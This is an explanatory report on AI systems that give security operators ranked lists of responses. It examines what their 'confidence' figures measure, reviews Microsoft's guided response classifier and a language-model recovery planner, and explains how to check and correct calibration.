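# Ranked response options generated by AI for security operators: calibration, compliance and reliance

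## Security operators and ranked lists of responses

Security operators respond to attacks and break-ins as they happen. Most research on their work concerns the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems and respond to attacks. Operators in a SOC are usually called analysts. Other operators guard buildings and sites from control rooms. Some AI systems now give operators a list of possible responses, ranked from best to worst, often with a probability or "confidence" beside each. How far an operator should trust the top-ranked option depends on what that number measures, and "confidence" can mean at least four different things.

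### From alert to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. A detector, which may be a hand-written rule or a trained model, picks out suspicious events and raises an alert. Related alerts are grouped into an incident, which the analyst handles as one case. NIST uses the word "incident" only for occurrences that actually endanger a system or break the rules. Security products and *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) use it more loosely, for any group of linked alerts.

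The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert or incident is a real attack and how urgently it needs attention. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Junior "tier 1" analysts take the first look and pass anything serious or puzzling to tier 2 analysts, who investigate and make repairs. The most experienced staff handle major incidents and search for attackers that no alert has caught. The response begins once an attack looks real. According to *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), the team must find out how far the attack has spread, secure the evidence, contain and evict the attacker, harden the system against a repeat and restore critical services.

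In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues use records from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications to reconstruct an attack there. The case gives an idea of the pace of an attack and the response to it. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker got into a misconfigured database server, and two minutes later began downloading files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off more than a thousand alerts. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, confirmed that a download was malicious and suspended related servers. On 23 December, six weeks after the break-in, they restored an image of the server for forensic study and shut it down.

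Six weeks was not unusual. Analysts at the centre spotted 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. Nelson and colleagues report more generally that recovery used to take a day or two and now often takes weeks or months.

### Who approves an action

An analyst can rarely do all of this on their own authority. The SOC protects systems it does not own, as the training company SANS Institute points out, and other people use those systems for their work. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US non-profit, therefore recommends a charter, signed by the organisation's executives, that states what the SOC may do and what it can expect of other departments. For day-to-day decisions, analysts follow playbooks, which are written or machine-readable procedures for each type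 of incident. Playbooks set out the steps to take and the people to call when a decision exceeds the analyst's authority.

An analyst might be free to lock a user's account but need a manager's agreement to take a busy server offline. A ranked list can present both options as if they were equally available.

### False alarms and lost minutes

Few of the alerts that reach an analyst come from successful attacks. In the supercomputing centre's logs for 2018 to 2022, Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day and could link about one in ten thousand to a true compromise. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The exact shares will differ elsewhere, since this is a single research network and more open to outsiders than a company's would be.

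False alerts would outnumber real ones even with a much better detector. Suppose ten records in 100,000 come from real attacks, and a detector catches all ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. It raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. Stefan Axelsson worked out this arithmetic for intrusion detection, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats the later research on alert overload as a response to it.

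In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), which presents an AI investigation tool, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a single high-severity alert. At that rate, an analyst could handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break. Hammar and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes may be enough for ransomware (malicious software that locks up files for money) to encrypt systems or spread across the network. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe analysts who, under this load, suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign.

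Security operators can judge an alarm correctly without identifying its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from the centre's own alarms. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations named the actual cause, and neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better explanations. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the gap is wide enough to support the researchers' conclusion that analysts need tools that help them understand a decision as well as make it.

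Overloaded operators are an obvious market for ranked advice, but most of their overload comes from triage, and a ranked list of responses helps with the step after that. The list saves little time if an operator must still spend 20 minutes finding out whether there is an attack.

### The physical security control room

The second setting is the room where operators watch camera feeds, door sensors and intruder alarms. They can respond by, for example, sending a guard, locking a door, speaking over a loudspeaker or calling the police. As in the first setting, many alarms are harmless and operators have little time, but here a wrong response may put a guard or a bystander in danger. Writing for ASIS International, the professional body for security managers, Baruch Sachs argues that AI should present "ranked options with context and confidence levels" and leave the final decision to people,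 but he does not support this recommendation with a trial. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that few organisations monitor IT, cyber security and physical security together.

### A hospital server

Take a hospital whose records server shows signs of credential theft, meaning that someone may be using a stolen password to reach patient files. An AI system puts the chance that the attack is real at 0.30. It then offers the operator this list:

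| Rank | Response option | Chance of stopping an attack within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate the server from the network | 0.90 |
| 2 | Disable the account | 0.75 |
| 3 | Keep watching, with extra logging | 0.20 |

The figures on the right are outcome probabilities, the estimated chances that a stated result follows if the operator carries out a given response. Here the result is that the attack stops within an hour, assuming there is an attack. The three figures can add up to 1.85 because each applies to a different response. Watching scores above zero because an attack may stall by itself, or the extra logs may allow someone to step in early enough.

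### Four meanings of "confidence"

If the screen dropped the column heading and printed only "confidence: 0.90" beside the first option, a hurried operator could easily read this as the chance that the attack is real, which is 0.30. Of 100 such alarms, about 30 are real attacks. Isolating the server every time would stop 27 of them, but would needlessly cut doctors off from patient records in the 70 false alarms. Disabling the account would stop 22 or 23. Isolation's 15-point lead on the screen therefore amounts to four or five more attacks stopped per 100 alarms.

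The same 0.90 might instead be the chance that past analysts would have chosen this action. Systems that learn from old cases, such as Microsoft's guided response system, produce numbers of this kind. In the records that Freitas and Gharib used, 67% of the labelled actions contained an account and 23% isolated a device. A model trained on such a history could well put disabling the account at the top of the hospital's list. The number would be the same whether analysts favoured that action because it worked or because it was the quickest one they had permission to take. A quick check is to add up the probabilities for all the possible actions. If the model must pick a single action, they sum to one, but outcome probabilities need not.

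Options can also be ranked by predicted time to recovery. Hammar and colleagues have a language model propose several actions, simulate the consequences of each, and select the one with the shortest expected recovery time. Lower is better on this measure, and using it can reverse the order of the list. Isolating the hospital's server may be the surest way to stop the thief but also the slowest way to get back to normal work, if staff then have to check and reconnect every system that depends on it. If a designer converts the hours into a score between 0 and 1 and labels it "confidence", the operator can't see that the score measures recovery time or that the top option may not be the surest way to stop the attack.

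An outcome probability is closest to what an operator wants to know when choosing between responses, but it must specify the result and the deadline. "Stops the attack" could mean that the attacker loses access to one server or to the whole network, and that this happens within an hour or within a day. Unless both are specified, nobody can check later whether the probability was right.

### Terms for judging the numbers

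Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system gives isolation a probability of 0.90 in each of a hundred real attacks, and isolation stops about ninety of them within an hour, the figure is well calibrated. The test has to measure the outcome that the probability refers to, because a system may predict analysts' choices almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about which choices stop attacks.

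The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, and it depends heavily on what counts as a case. Yang and colleagues counted raw network alerts and got a base rate of roughly 0.01%. Freitas and Gharib counted incidents that customers' analysts had already graded, and 19% of those were real. The hospital's 0.30 is an estimate made after looking at the evidence in a particular case. A system that starts from the wrong base rate will tend to get that estimate wrong, however well it analyzes the logs.

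A system can abstain, which means it gives no recommendation and leaves the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does give one. Microsoft's system offered triage advice on 41% of incidents in 2024 because it withheld predictions that missed a set standard of precision. Accuracy figures mean little without coverage, since a system can score well by answering the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to the operator.

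Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known it was wrong. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, a scheduled vulnerability scan triggered one alarm, and the asset database listed the machine responsible as a scanner. An operator who isolated that machine because of a high score, without checking the database, would be over-relying. If no information available to the operator could have exposed the error, the fault lies with the system.

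### Adoption in 2026

The 2026 surveys described here cover AI tools of every kind, and none reports separately on ranked lists of responses. Most also come from companies with products to sell. Crowley's survey for SANS, whose sponsors include Dataminr, a seller of AI-generated alerts, found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, which the AI company Crogl commissioned, according to CIO Dive, put adoption at 62% of organisations. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* reports that 87% of more than 700 security leaders surveyed by the vendor Gurucul and its partner Cybersecurity Insiders were deploying, piloting or evaluating such tools.

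The figures vary less for established use. In Crowley's survey, 36% of respondents have made AI part of a defined workflow; the others who use it do so on their own initiative, often without rules or checks. Gurucul puts use across core detection and response at 31%. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, by Prophet Security, another vendor, reports that 40% of respondents are deploying AI in the SOC and 56% are still evaluating or piloting it. About a third is a fair estimate, and it is more believable because some of the figures come from firms with an interest in reporting higher ones.

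Satisfaction lags behind. In the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, which drew on roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% said that AI had delivered excellent value and 19% good value, as reported by The Hacker News (2026). In a separate SANS survey of 536 professionals, two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*).

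## How the options are produced and ordered

A ranked list needs a set of possible actions and a rule for ordering them. In older systems, engineers wrote a fixed list of actions and software scored each one. Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, which Freitas and Gharib describe, learns from past cases which of three actions an analyst would probably take. Hammar and colleagues built a planner in which a language model both writes the actions and predicts their effects.

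### Fixed lists and simulators

An intrusion response system is software that reacts to an attack, either by advising an analyst or by acting on its own. Freitas and Gharib cite examples from as early as 2002 and sort them by how they choose a response. Some follow hand-written rules, some weigh several goals at once, and others use game theory or reinforcement learning. Most try to balance the damage an attack would do against the disruption a response would cause.

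The simplest way to rank a fixed list is to rate each countermeasure for cost and benefit and then sort. *Survivor* (2019), which helps ordinary operating systems keep working through an intrusion, rates them with words such as "low" and "high". Ratings in money would need accurate asset values and records of past intrusions, and *Survivor* assumes that defenders have neither. It acknowledges that verbal ratings are less accurate and more open to bias.

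*REACT* (2024), which responds to intrusions in vehicles, selects the best response from a numbered list that includes "No Action" as entry 31. It then checks that the vehicle can carry out the response and selects another if it can't. After a set delay, it has the intrusion detector check whether the response worked. Neither Copilot Guided Response nor the language-model planner, as published, has an equivalent of this last step.

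Sorting works less well when one action isn't enough or when the right action depends on what the attacker does next. *Joint Security-vs-QoS Game Theoretical Optimization for Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (2023) notes in its review of earlier methods that a single countermeasure can't stop an attacker who is advancing along several paths. Game-theoretic systems treat a response as a move against an opponent who will reply to it. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly tries out responses and gradually favours those that lead to good results.

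According to Hammar and colleagues, these methods all depend on a simulator that captures how the system changes under attack and under each defensive action, and good simulators are rarely available. A faithful simulator would have to reproduce an organisation's machines, software and users, keep up with every change to them, and predict how an attacker would react to being blocked. During a real incident, the defenders often don't know how far the attacker has got, so they wouldn't know what starting conditions to give the simulator.

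Researchers rely on simplified simulations. A standard one, CAGE-2, simulates a patient and skilled attacker on a company network, with only around 20 attacker and defender actions. Older methods do well in such simulations. A common reinforcement-learning program recovered from simulated attacks about as quickly as the language-model planner. But it needed 10 to 20 minutes of training in a simulator for each type of incident, and no simulator is available for a real incident.

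### Bayesian ranking for industrial systems

*Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) covers systems such as power grids and railways, where a hasty software patch can shut down equipment. It replaces the simulator with a Bayesian network, a diagram of what can cause what, with a probability attached to each link. The network connects pieces of equipment, their weaknesses, and hazards such as a power cut.

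The method first assigns each publicly catalogued weakness a probability that attackers will exploit it. This is the highest of three public figures: a forecast for the next 30 days, an estimate built up from past forecasts, and a value of 1 if the weakness is in a catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. The method then multiplies this probability by a factor between 0.25 and 1 for how feasible an attack is on the particular system. For example, one weakness in the cloud software for a brand of solar inverter has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 but an exploitation probability of 0.048, which a feasibility factor of 0.75 reduces to 0.036.

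An optimiser then proposes thousands of "portfolios", each specifying how strongly to counter each weakness. For each portfolio, the network calculates the chances of a successful attack and of severe damage, and how much of the system stays available. The optimiser keeps the portfolios that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other portfolio does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. In the hospital example, isolating the server and disabling the account could both be kept, because isolating the server stops more attacks while disabling the account interrupts less work.

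Pareto-optimal choices have no natural order, so Huang and colleagues add one. They repeat the search 100 times, with 10,000 trials each, and rank the weaknesses by how strongly the best portfolios counter them. The operator gets a list of weaknesses to deal with first, and still has to turn it into a list of actions.

For the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the best portfolio called for near-maximum effort on all eleven weaknesses, and seven of them ranked about equally, which gives an operator little help in deciding where to start. Such a ranking also depends heavily on its inputs. For a hypothetical attack on railway signalling, the researchers tried two sources for the exploitation probabilities. Most of the probabilities were about 0.5 from one source and well under 0.02 from the other. The overall chance of a successful attack was 0.157 with both sources, but the ranking of the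 weaknesses changed.

Other inputs were placeholders. Lacking field data, the researchers gave every countermeasure a 0.5 chance of causing trouble itself, so the method couldn't distinguish a risky patch from a harmless one. They acknowledge that they had no independently verified correct answer to compare against. Their overall risk score was 3.9% for the Ukrainian attack, which really happened, and 43% for a hypothetical attack on solar inverters. They explain that attacks with many steps score lower because the method multiplies the steps' probabilities, and they advise against using the score alone.

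Speed is also a problem during an attack. Three runs took about five minutes on parallel processors. At that rate, the 100 runs used for each published ranking would take nearly three hours unless more processors shared the work.

### Copilot Guided Response

Microsoft's system avoids both simulators and hand-set probabilities by learning from what its customers' analysts did. It gives three kinds of help. It grades an incident as a real attack, a false alarm or harmless activity, it finds similar past incidents, and it recommends actions. Despite the name "Copilot", Freitas and Gharib report that none of this used a language model in 2024. The action recommendations came from a conventional classifier, built in these steps:

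1. The system collects alerts from customers in one region of the world. Each alert carries labels, such as the organisation, the detector that raised it and its severity, along with 67 numerical features that Microsoft's security researchers helped to design.
2. It sets aside the alerts on which an analyst took one of three actions: contain a user account, isolate a machine or stop a virtual machine.
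3. It turns the labels into columns of zeros and ones, which produces tens of thousands of columns, and compresses them into 40 that keep 95% of the variation.
4. Once a week it trains a random forest on the result. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts an alert by a chain of yes-or-no questions. The share of trees that favour an action normally serves as its score.
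5. Every 15 minutes it runs the new alerts through the forest and drops any recommendation that falls below a precision threshold of 0.9.
6. Hand-written rules work out which user or machine the action should apply to, and the system gathers the recommendations for single alerts into a set for the whole incident.

Because of the last step, an analyst may see "contain this user" next to "isolate this laptop" even though the two are not alternatives and may address different alerts in the same incident. With the hospital's list, by contrast, the operator chooses between responses to one problem.

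A precision threshold of 0.9 means that at least nine in ten of the recommendations that pass should turn out to be correct. This figure applies to them as a group, so a recommendation that only just passes may well be less reliable than the average.

"Keep watching" can never appear on the list, because the forest trains only on alerts where an analyst acted. Each score estimates how likely it is that the analyst chose that action, given that they took one of the three. In the hospital example, 70 of 100 alarms are false, but the forest's score for disabling the account could still be close to 1 on all 70.

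An alert that arrives just after one batch starts may wait 15 minutes for the next, and ransomware can do serious damage in that time.

### What the 2024 results measured

The classifier's average macro-F1 score on past cases was 0.99 out of 1. An F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of the true cases of an action that the model finds. The macro version gives each action equal weight, however rare.

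Freitas and Gharib attribute the score to the relative simplicity of the task. With only three actions to choose from, the type of alert is probably enough to predict the action in most cases, since a stolen password usually calls for action on an account and malware for action on a machine. In the three busiest regions, 86% of the actions were to contain an account, so a program that always recommended this would have matched the analysts that often, though its macro-F1 would have been poor. The researchers also split the alerts at random into training and test sets, so near-identical alerts from the same detector and customer could appear in both. This makes the test easier than one that uses alerts from a later month.

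Coverage in live use was 62%. Many alerts call for an action outside the three, such as deleting an email or blocking a web address, and analysts take no action on most alerts. Users responded positively to 89% of the recommendations, but this figure combines all three kinds of help and is based on whether users confirmed or dismissed each suggestion. An analyst who clicks "confirm" found the advice reasonable at the time, but usually can't yet know whether the attack will stop.

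Analysts' judgement supplies the training labels, the test answers, the meaning of the precision threshold and the user feedback, none of which depends on what happened to the attack. If every account containment in Microsoft's records had failed because the attackers had kept another way in, the training data and the 0.99 would be the same. The score measures agreement with past analysts, so it is a good guide to success only if they usually chose actions that worked, and not merely the ones they had permission to take.

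GUIDE, the dataset that Microsoft released with the paper, also doesn't record whether a response worked. Its columns cover the customer's grade for each incident, the action and the final verdict on the threat. It holds 13 million pieces of evidence from 1.6 million alerts, which make up a million incidents at 6,100 organisations over two weeks. Customers had graded all of the incidents, but only about 26,000 also have a record of the action taken. Researchers can therefore use GUIDE to train a model that imitates analysts better, but not to find out which responses stop attacks.

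In 2026 Microsoft still describes guided response as learning from previous investigations to generate response actions. It now also uses generative AI to summarise incidents, and the recommended steps appear beside the summary without the analyst asking for them. Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* explains that administrators can upload their organisation's guidelines to improve the recommendations. In late 2025 Microsoft began extending Security Copilot to every customer on its Microsoft 365 E5 plan. The 2024 figures are for a classifier with three possible actions and don't measure the accuracy of what customers see today.

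### A language model that plans a recovery

The planner by Hammar and colleagues ranks actions by what it predicts will happen after each one. It runs on a fairly small language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers fine-tuned on 68,000 examples of incidents and suitable responses. Only 500 of these came from attacks they staged on their own test network. Two larger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, generated the rest.

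When an incident arrives, the planner picks out identifying details from the logs, such as the code number of a software flaw, and looks them up in threat databases. The model can then suggest a fix for a flaw discovered after its training ended, where it might otherwise suggest nothing more specific than isolating the machine.

The planner tracks progress as a "recovery state" of six numbers, one for each part of the response: containment, assessment of the attack's scope, preservation of evidence, eviction of the attacker, hardening, and restoration of services. Each number runs from 0 (not started) to 1 (complete).

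Hammar and colleagues allowed only 0 or 1 for each in the first version of the paper, from August 2025. The final version allows values in between, so blocking some of the attacker's traffic can count as partial containment.

Planning starts with all six numbers at 0. The language model proposes *N* candidate actions. For each candidate, it predicts the resulting state, then keeps proposing actions and predicting states until all six numbers reach 1. It repeats this simulation *M* times per candidate. The planner averages the recovery time across the *M* simulations and picks the candidate with the lowest average. It then predicts the new state and repeats the procedure for the next step. In the published tests, *N* and *M* were both 3, so each step of the plan needed nine simulated recoveries.

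In symbols, the planner estimates the following quantity for each action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *I*) × *J*(*s′*)

Here *c* is the time the action takes, *I* is the information about the incident, and *p* is the model's probability that the action leads to state *s′*. *J* is the expected time from that state to full recovery, and the sum runs over all states that might follow. The planner picks the action with the smallest *Q*.

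Suppose the hospital's three options go through this process, with time measured in steps. The imagined recoveries take 6, 7 and 8 steps after disabling the account, 8, 9 and 10 after isolating the server, and 11, 12 and 13 after continuing to watch. The averages are 7, 9 and 12, so the planner disables the account. As this invented example shows, the method ranks all the candidates, although the published version keeps only the top one. A designer could show an operator the full list without extra computation.

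The planner writes the entire plan before anyone carries out the first step. If the model wrongly predicts that disabling the account will lock the thief out, every later step builds on that mistake. Partly for this reason, the researchers see the output as decision support, and they want a person to oversee critical decisions.

### The test on 30 incidents

The researchers tested the planner on logs from 25 attacks and 5 false alarms, using four public datasets of staged attacks. For comparison, they gave the same incidents to three frontier models from 2025. The scores below are average recovery times, so lower is better.

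| Dataset | Planner | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
| Average | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |

The planner's average was 22% shorter than o3's, hence the paper's "up to 22%", and 17% shorter than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three. About 8% of the planner's actions were ineffective and 3% of its recoveries failed, compared with 11% and 3.3% for Gemini, so the two models failed to recover the system about equally often.

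"Recovery time" is a misleading name for these scores, because they are based on the number of actions and not on how long they take. Each action counts as one unit, or two if it includes unnecessary steps. Hammar and colleagues also give an example in which containing an attack takes a minute and copying the evidence takes two hours. In the test, each would count as one unit, so a plan with 22% fewer units might save an organisation hours or almost no time.

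The planner's lead also varies by dataset. On CIC-IDS-2017, the four systems are practically level, with o3 slightly ahead. The planner's lead over o3 and DeepSeek-R1 is largest on CSLE-IDS-2024, which Hammar helped to compile. The attacks in that dataset exploit flaws such as Shellshock and SambaCry, and the researchers staged attacks on the same flaws to produce their first training examples. This overlap doesn't mean that the model had seen the test logs, but it had been trained on similar attacks. Without that dataset, the lead would shrink to 14% over Gemini, 18% over o3 and 12% over DeepSeek-R1.

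Planning accounts for much of the result. When the researchers switched it off, the small model's score rose to 20.87, worse than any of the frontier models. They don't report how a frontier model performs with the same planning step. That comparison would be more useful to anyone choosing a system now, since newer models have replaced all three.

False alarms made up only a sixth of the test, a far smaller share than in a real SOC, and the published averages combine them with the attacks. The test therefore gives little idea of how the planner behaves when the right response is to do nothing. No analysts used the planner, and the researchers leave trials in a working SOC to future work.

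### What three simulations can support

The planner produces expected times, but designers might be tempted to turn its simulations into outcome probabilities too. If the attack stops within an hour in two of three simulated recoveries, the screen could show a 67% chance.

With three simulations per action, the only possible figures are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the hospital's 0.90 and 0.75 could never appear. An operator could not rely on the order either. Suppose the model's simulations are perfectly realistic, so that isolation has a 90% chance of succeeding in each one and disabling the account has a 75% chance. With three simulations of each, isolation ranks first only 46% of the time. The two tie 41% of the time, and disabling the account ranks first the remaining 13%.

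Running 100 simulations per action would fix the coarseness, cutting the typical random error on the 75% from 25 percentage points to about 4. But extra runs can't correct the model's own errors, because all the simulations come from the same model. If the thief holds a login session that stays active after the account is disabled, and the model omits this, even a thousand simulations will wrongly show that disabling the account works. Averaging over simulations measures only how consistent the model is, so checking whether it is right requires a comparison with real incidents.

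### The guarantee against useless actions

Hammar and colleagues also offer a two-part mathematical guarantee. They call an action "hallucinated", or useless, if it leaves the expected recovery time unchanged, as a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist would. The planner will pick a useful action if at least one of the *N* candidates is useful and the model's predictions are accurate enough. If the model proposes a useless action with probability *h*, the chance that all *N* candidates are useless is *h*^*N*.

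"Accurate enough" turns out to be a severe condition. The proof requires that

*δ* > 2*η* × *J* × (*J̃* + 1)

where *δ* is the smallest amount by which any useful action shortens the recovery, and *J* and *J̃* are the longest true and predicted recovery times. The error *η* is the largest total gap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Take 13 for both recovery times, which is close to the planner's average score, and suppose that even the least useful action saves a full unit. Then *η* must be below about 0.003. If an action really contains the attack 90% of the time and the model puts it at 91%, the error is already 0.02, seven times too large.

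The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the planner can still work well when the condition does not hold, though the proof then guarantees nothing. The researchers' measurements suggest that it does not hold. In the 2025 version of the paper, Hammar and colleagues note that the rate of useless actions fell roughly linearly as they added candidates, whereas the theory predicted a much steeper, exponential fall. They attribute the difference to the small number of simulations, and in the final version they show that ten simulations per action do better than three.

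The *h*^*N* formula has a separate weakness, which is that it holds only if *h* is the same for every incident and each candidate is an independent attempt. With *h* = 0.3 and three candidates, it gives 2.7%. Suppose instead that the model handles 70% of incidents perfectly and fails on the other 30%, perhaps because they involve equipment it has no information about. The average *h* is still 0.3, but on the hard incidents every candidate is useless, however many the planner asks for. The chance that all three are useless is then 30%, about eleven times the formula's figure.

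Real models will fall between these extremes. If *h* is 0.1 for half of all incidents and 0.5 for the other half, the figure is 6.3%. Any variation in *h* between incidents pushes the true rate above the formula's, so 2.7% is the best case for independent attempts. Buyers would want to see the rate for each type of incident, since an average can hide a type on which the system always fails.

The researchers estimated *h* from a sample of 30 actions and used a standard inequality to allow for sampling error. At 99% confidence, the allowance is 0.28, so a measured rate of 0.3 guarantees only that the true rate is below 0.58. Three candidates then give a bound of 19%, even if every incident is equally hard.

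An action counts as hallucinated only if it leaves the expected recovery time unchanged. This excludes the mistakes an operator would fear most, such as wiping the hospital server before anyone has copied the evidence or shutting down a healthy system that patients depend on, because they would make the recovery longer. The proof assumes that every action that isn't hallucinated shortens the recovery, so it assumes that harmful actions don't exist. In practice, the planner would often reject harmful actions because it looks for the shortest recovery time, but only if the model predicts the harm.

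*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a later method that can decline to recommend any action. It widens the definition of hallucination to any action that fails to shorten the expected recovery, so the definition now covers harmful actions. An action that shortens the recovery still counts as a success, whatever its other drawbacks.

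## Measuring and correcting the probabilities

To find out whether the hospital's 0.90 is right, someone has to go through a record of many past recommendations and compare the probability the system gave each one with whether the attack stopped within the hour.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write *p̂* for the probability that the system gives a response, and let *Y* be 1 if the stated result follows and 0 if it doesn't. By a definition adapted from *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), the system is perfectly calibrated if

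P(*Y* = 1 | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p*.

Calibration applies to groups of cases. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model may give 0.7 to both an easy case and a hard one. Suppose isolation stops 99% of attacks on laptops and 81% of attacks on servers, and a system gives 0.90 for both. The system is perfectly calibrated over an equal number of each. But for the hospital's operator, who is dealing with a server, the figure is nine points too high.

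Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to responses that work than to those that fail. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains. The AUROC is 1 when every correct item has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and it averages 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random.

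Options can be in the right order even when their probabilities are wrong. If the hospital's three probabilities are correct and a faulty display halves them to 0.45, 0.375 and 0.10, isolation still comes first and the AUROC doesn't change, but every displayed probability is far too low.

Probabilities can also be calibrated but uninformative. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a task in which people estimate the chance that a cell is a "blast" cell, and half of the cells are. Someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help distinguish blast cells from the others. Likewise, a security tool that showed the average success rate of past responses beside every option would be calibrated, but it would give the operator no reason to choose one option over another.

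AUROC figures can be misleading for ranked lists because they usually pool many cases. A system can score well by distinguishing easy incidents from hard ones, even if it can't rank the options for any single incident correctly.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

A reliability diagram shows how well probabilities are calibrated. The analyst sorts past recommendations into bins with similar probabilities, then plots the share that succeeded in each bin against the bin's average probability. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it show overconfidence.

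The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |success rateₘ − average probabilityₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of recommendations in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each probability:

Brier = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. If the true chance of success is *q* and the system states a probability of *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A system therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating.

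Take a tool with this record:

| Probability shown | Recommendations | Successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 72 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.02 |

Each bin holds half of the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The Brier score is 0.239. A tool that printed the overall success rate, 0.65, beside all 200 recommendations would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.228. It would score better than the real tool on both measures but would not help operators choose between recommendations. Changing the real tool's numbers to 0.72 and 0.58 lowers its Brier score to 0.223, slightly better than the constant guess. The tool's ranking therefore contained some information, though not much (the AUROC is 0.58), and its overconfidence had raised the Brier score by more than that information lowered it.

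The ECE has other weaknesses. Its value changes with the number of bins, and a model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by being highly confident about everything, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. An average can also hide opposite errors. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models that screen harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless items it wrongly flagged. The model with the lowest overall ECE missed the most harmful items. A buyer of ranked advice would want separate figures for each type of response.

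### Too few outcomes to check

Separate figures require enough outcomes of each type, and serious responses are rare. If isolation really works 90% of the time and the record holds 36 attempts, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 36) = 0.05

An observed rate between about 0.80 and 1.00 would then be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 900 attempts. A hospital that isolates a critical server three times a year would need twelve years to collect just 36 attempts, and it will have replaced most of its equipment by then.

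Small samples also inflate the ECE, because chance moves the observed rate away from the true one. With 36 outcomes, each given a probability of 0.90, a perfectly calibrated system would show an average gap of about 0.04 between the predicted and observed rates. Pooling records from several hospitals, or for several kinds of isolation, would supply more data, but it could mix the laptops with the servers again.

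### Three ways to correct the numbers

Designers can adjust a system's probabilities without retraining it, provided they have past cases with known outcomes that the system didn't train on.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve:

1. Convert each past probability to log-odds, *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
2. Find the two numbers *a* and *b* that make the recorded outcomes most likely under the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).
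3. Put every new probability through the same formula.

For the 200 recommendations above, *a* is about 0.35 and *b* about 0.18, which turns 0.90 into 0.72 and 0.60 into 0.58.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of success:

1. Sort the past cases by score and mark each one 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. Wherever a group of cases has a higher success rate than the group scored just above it, merge the two and use their average.
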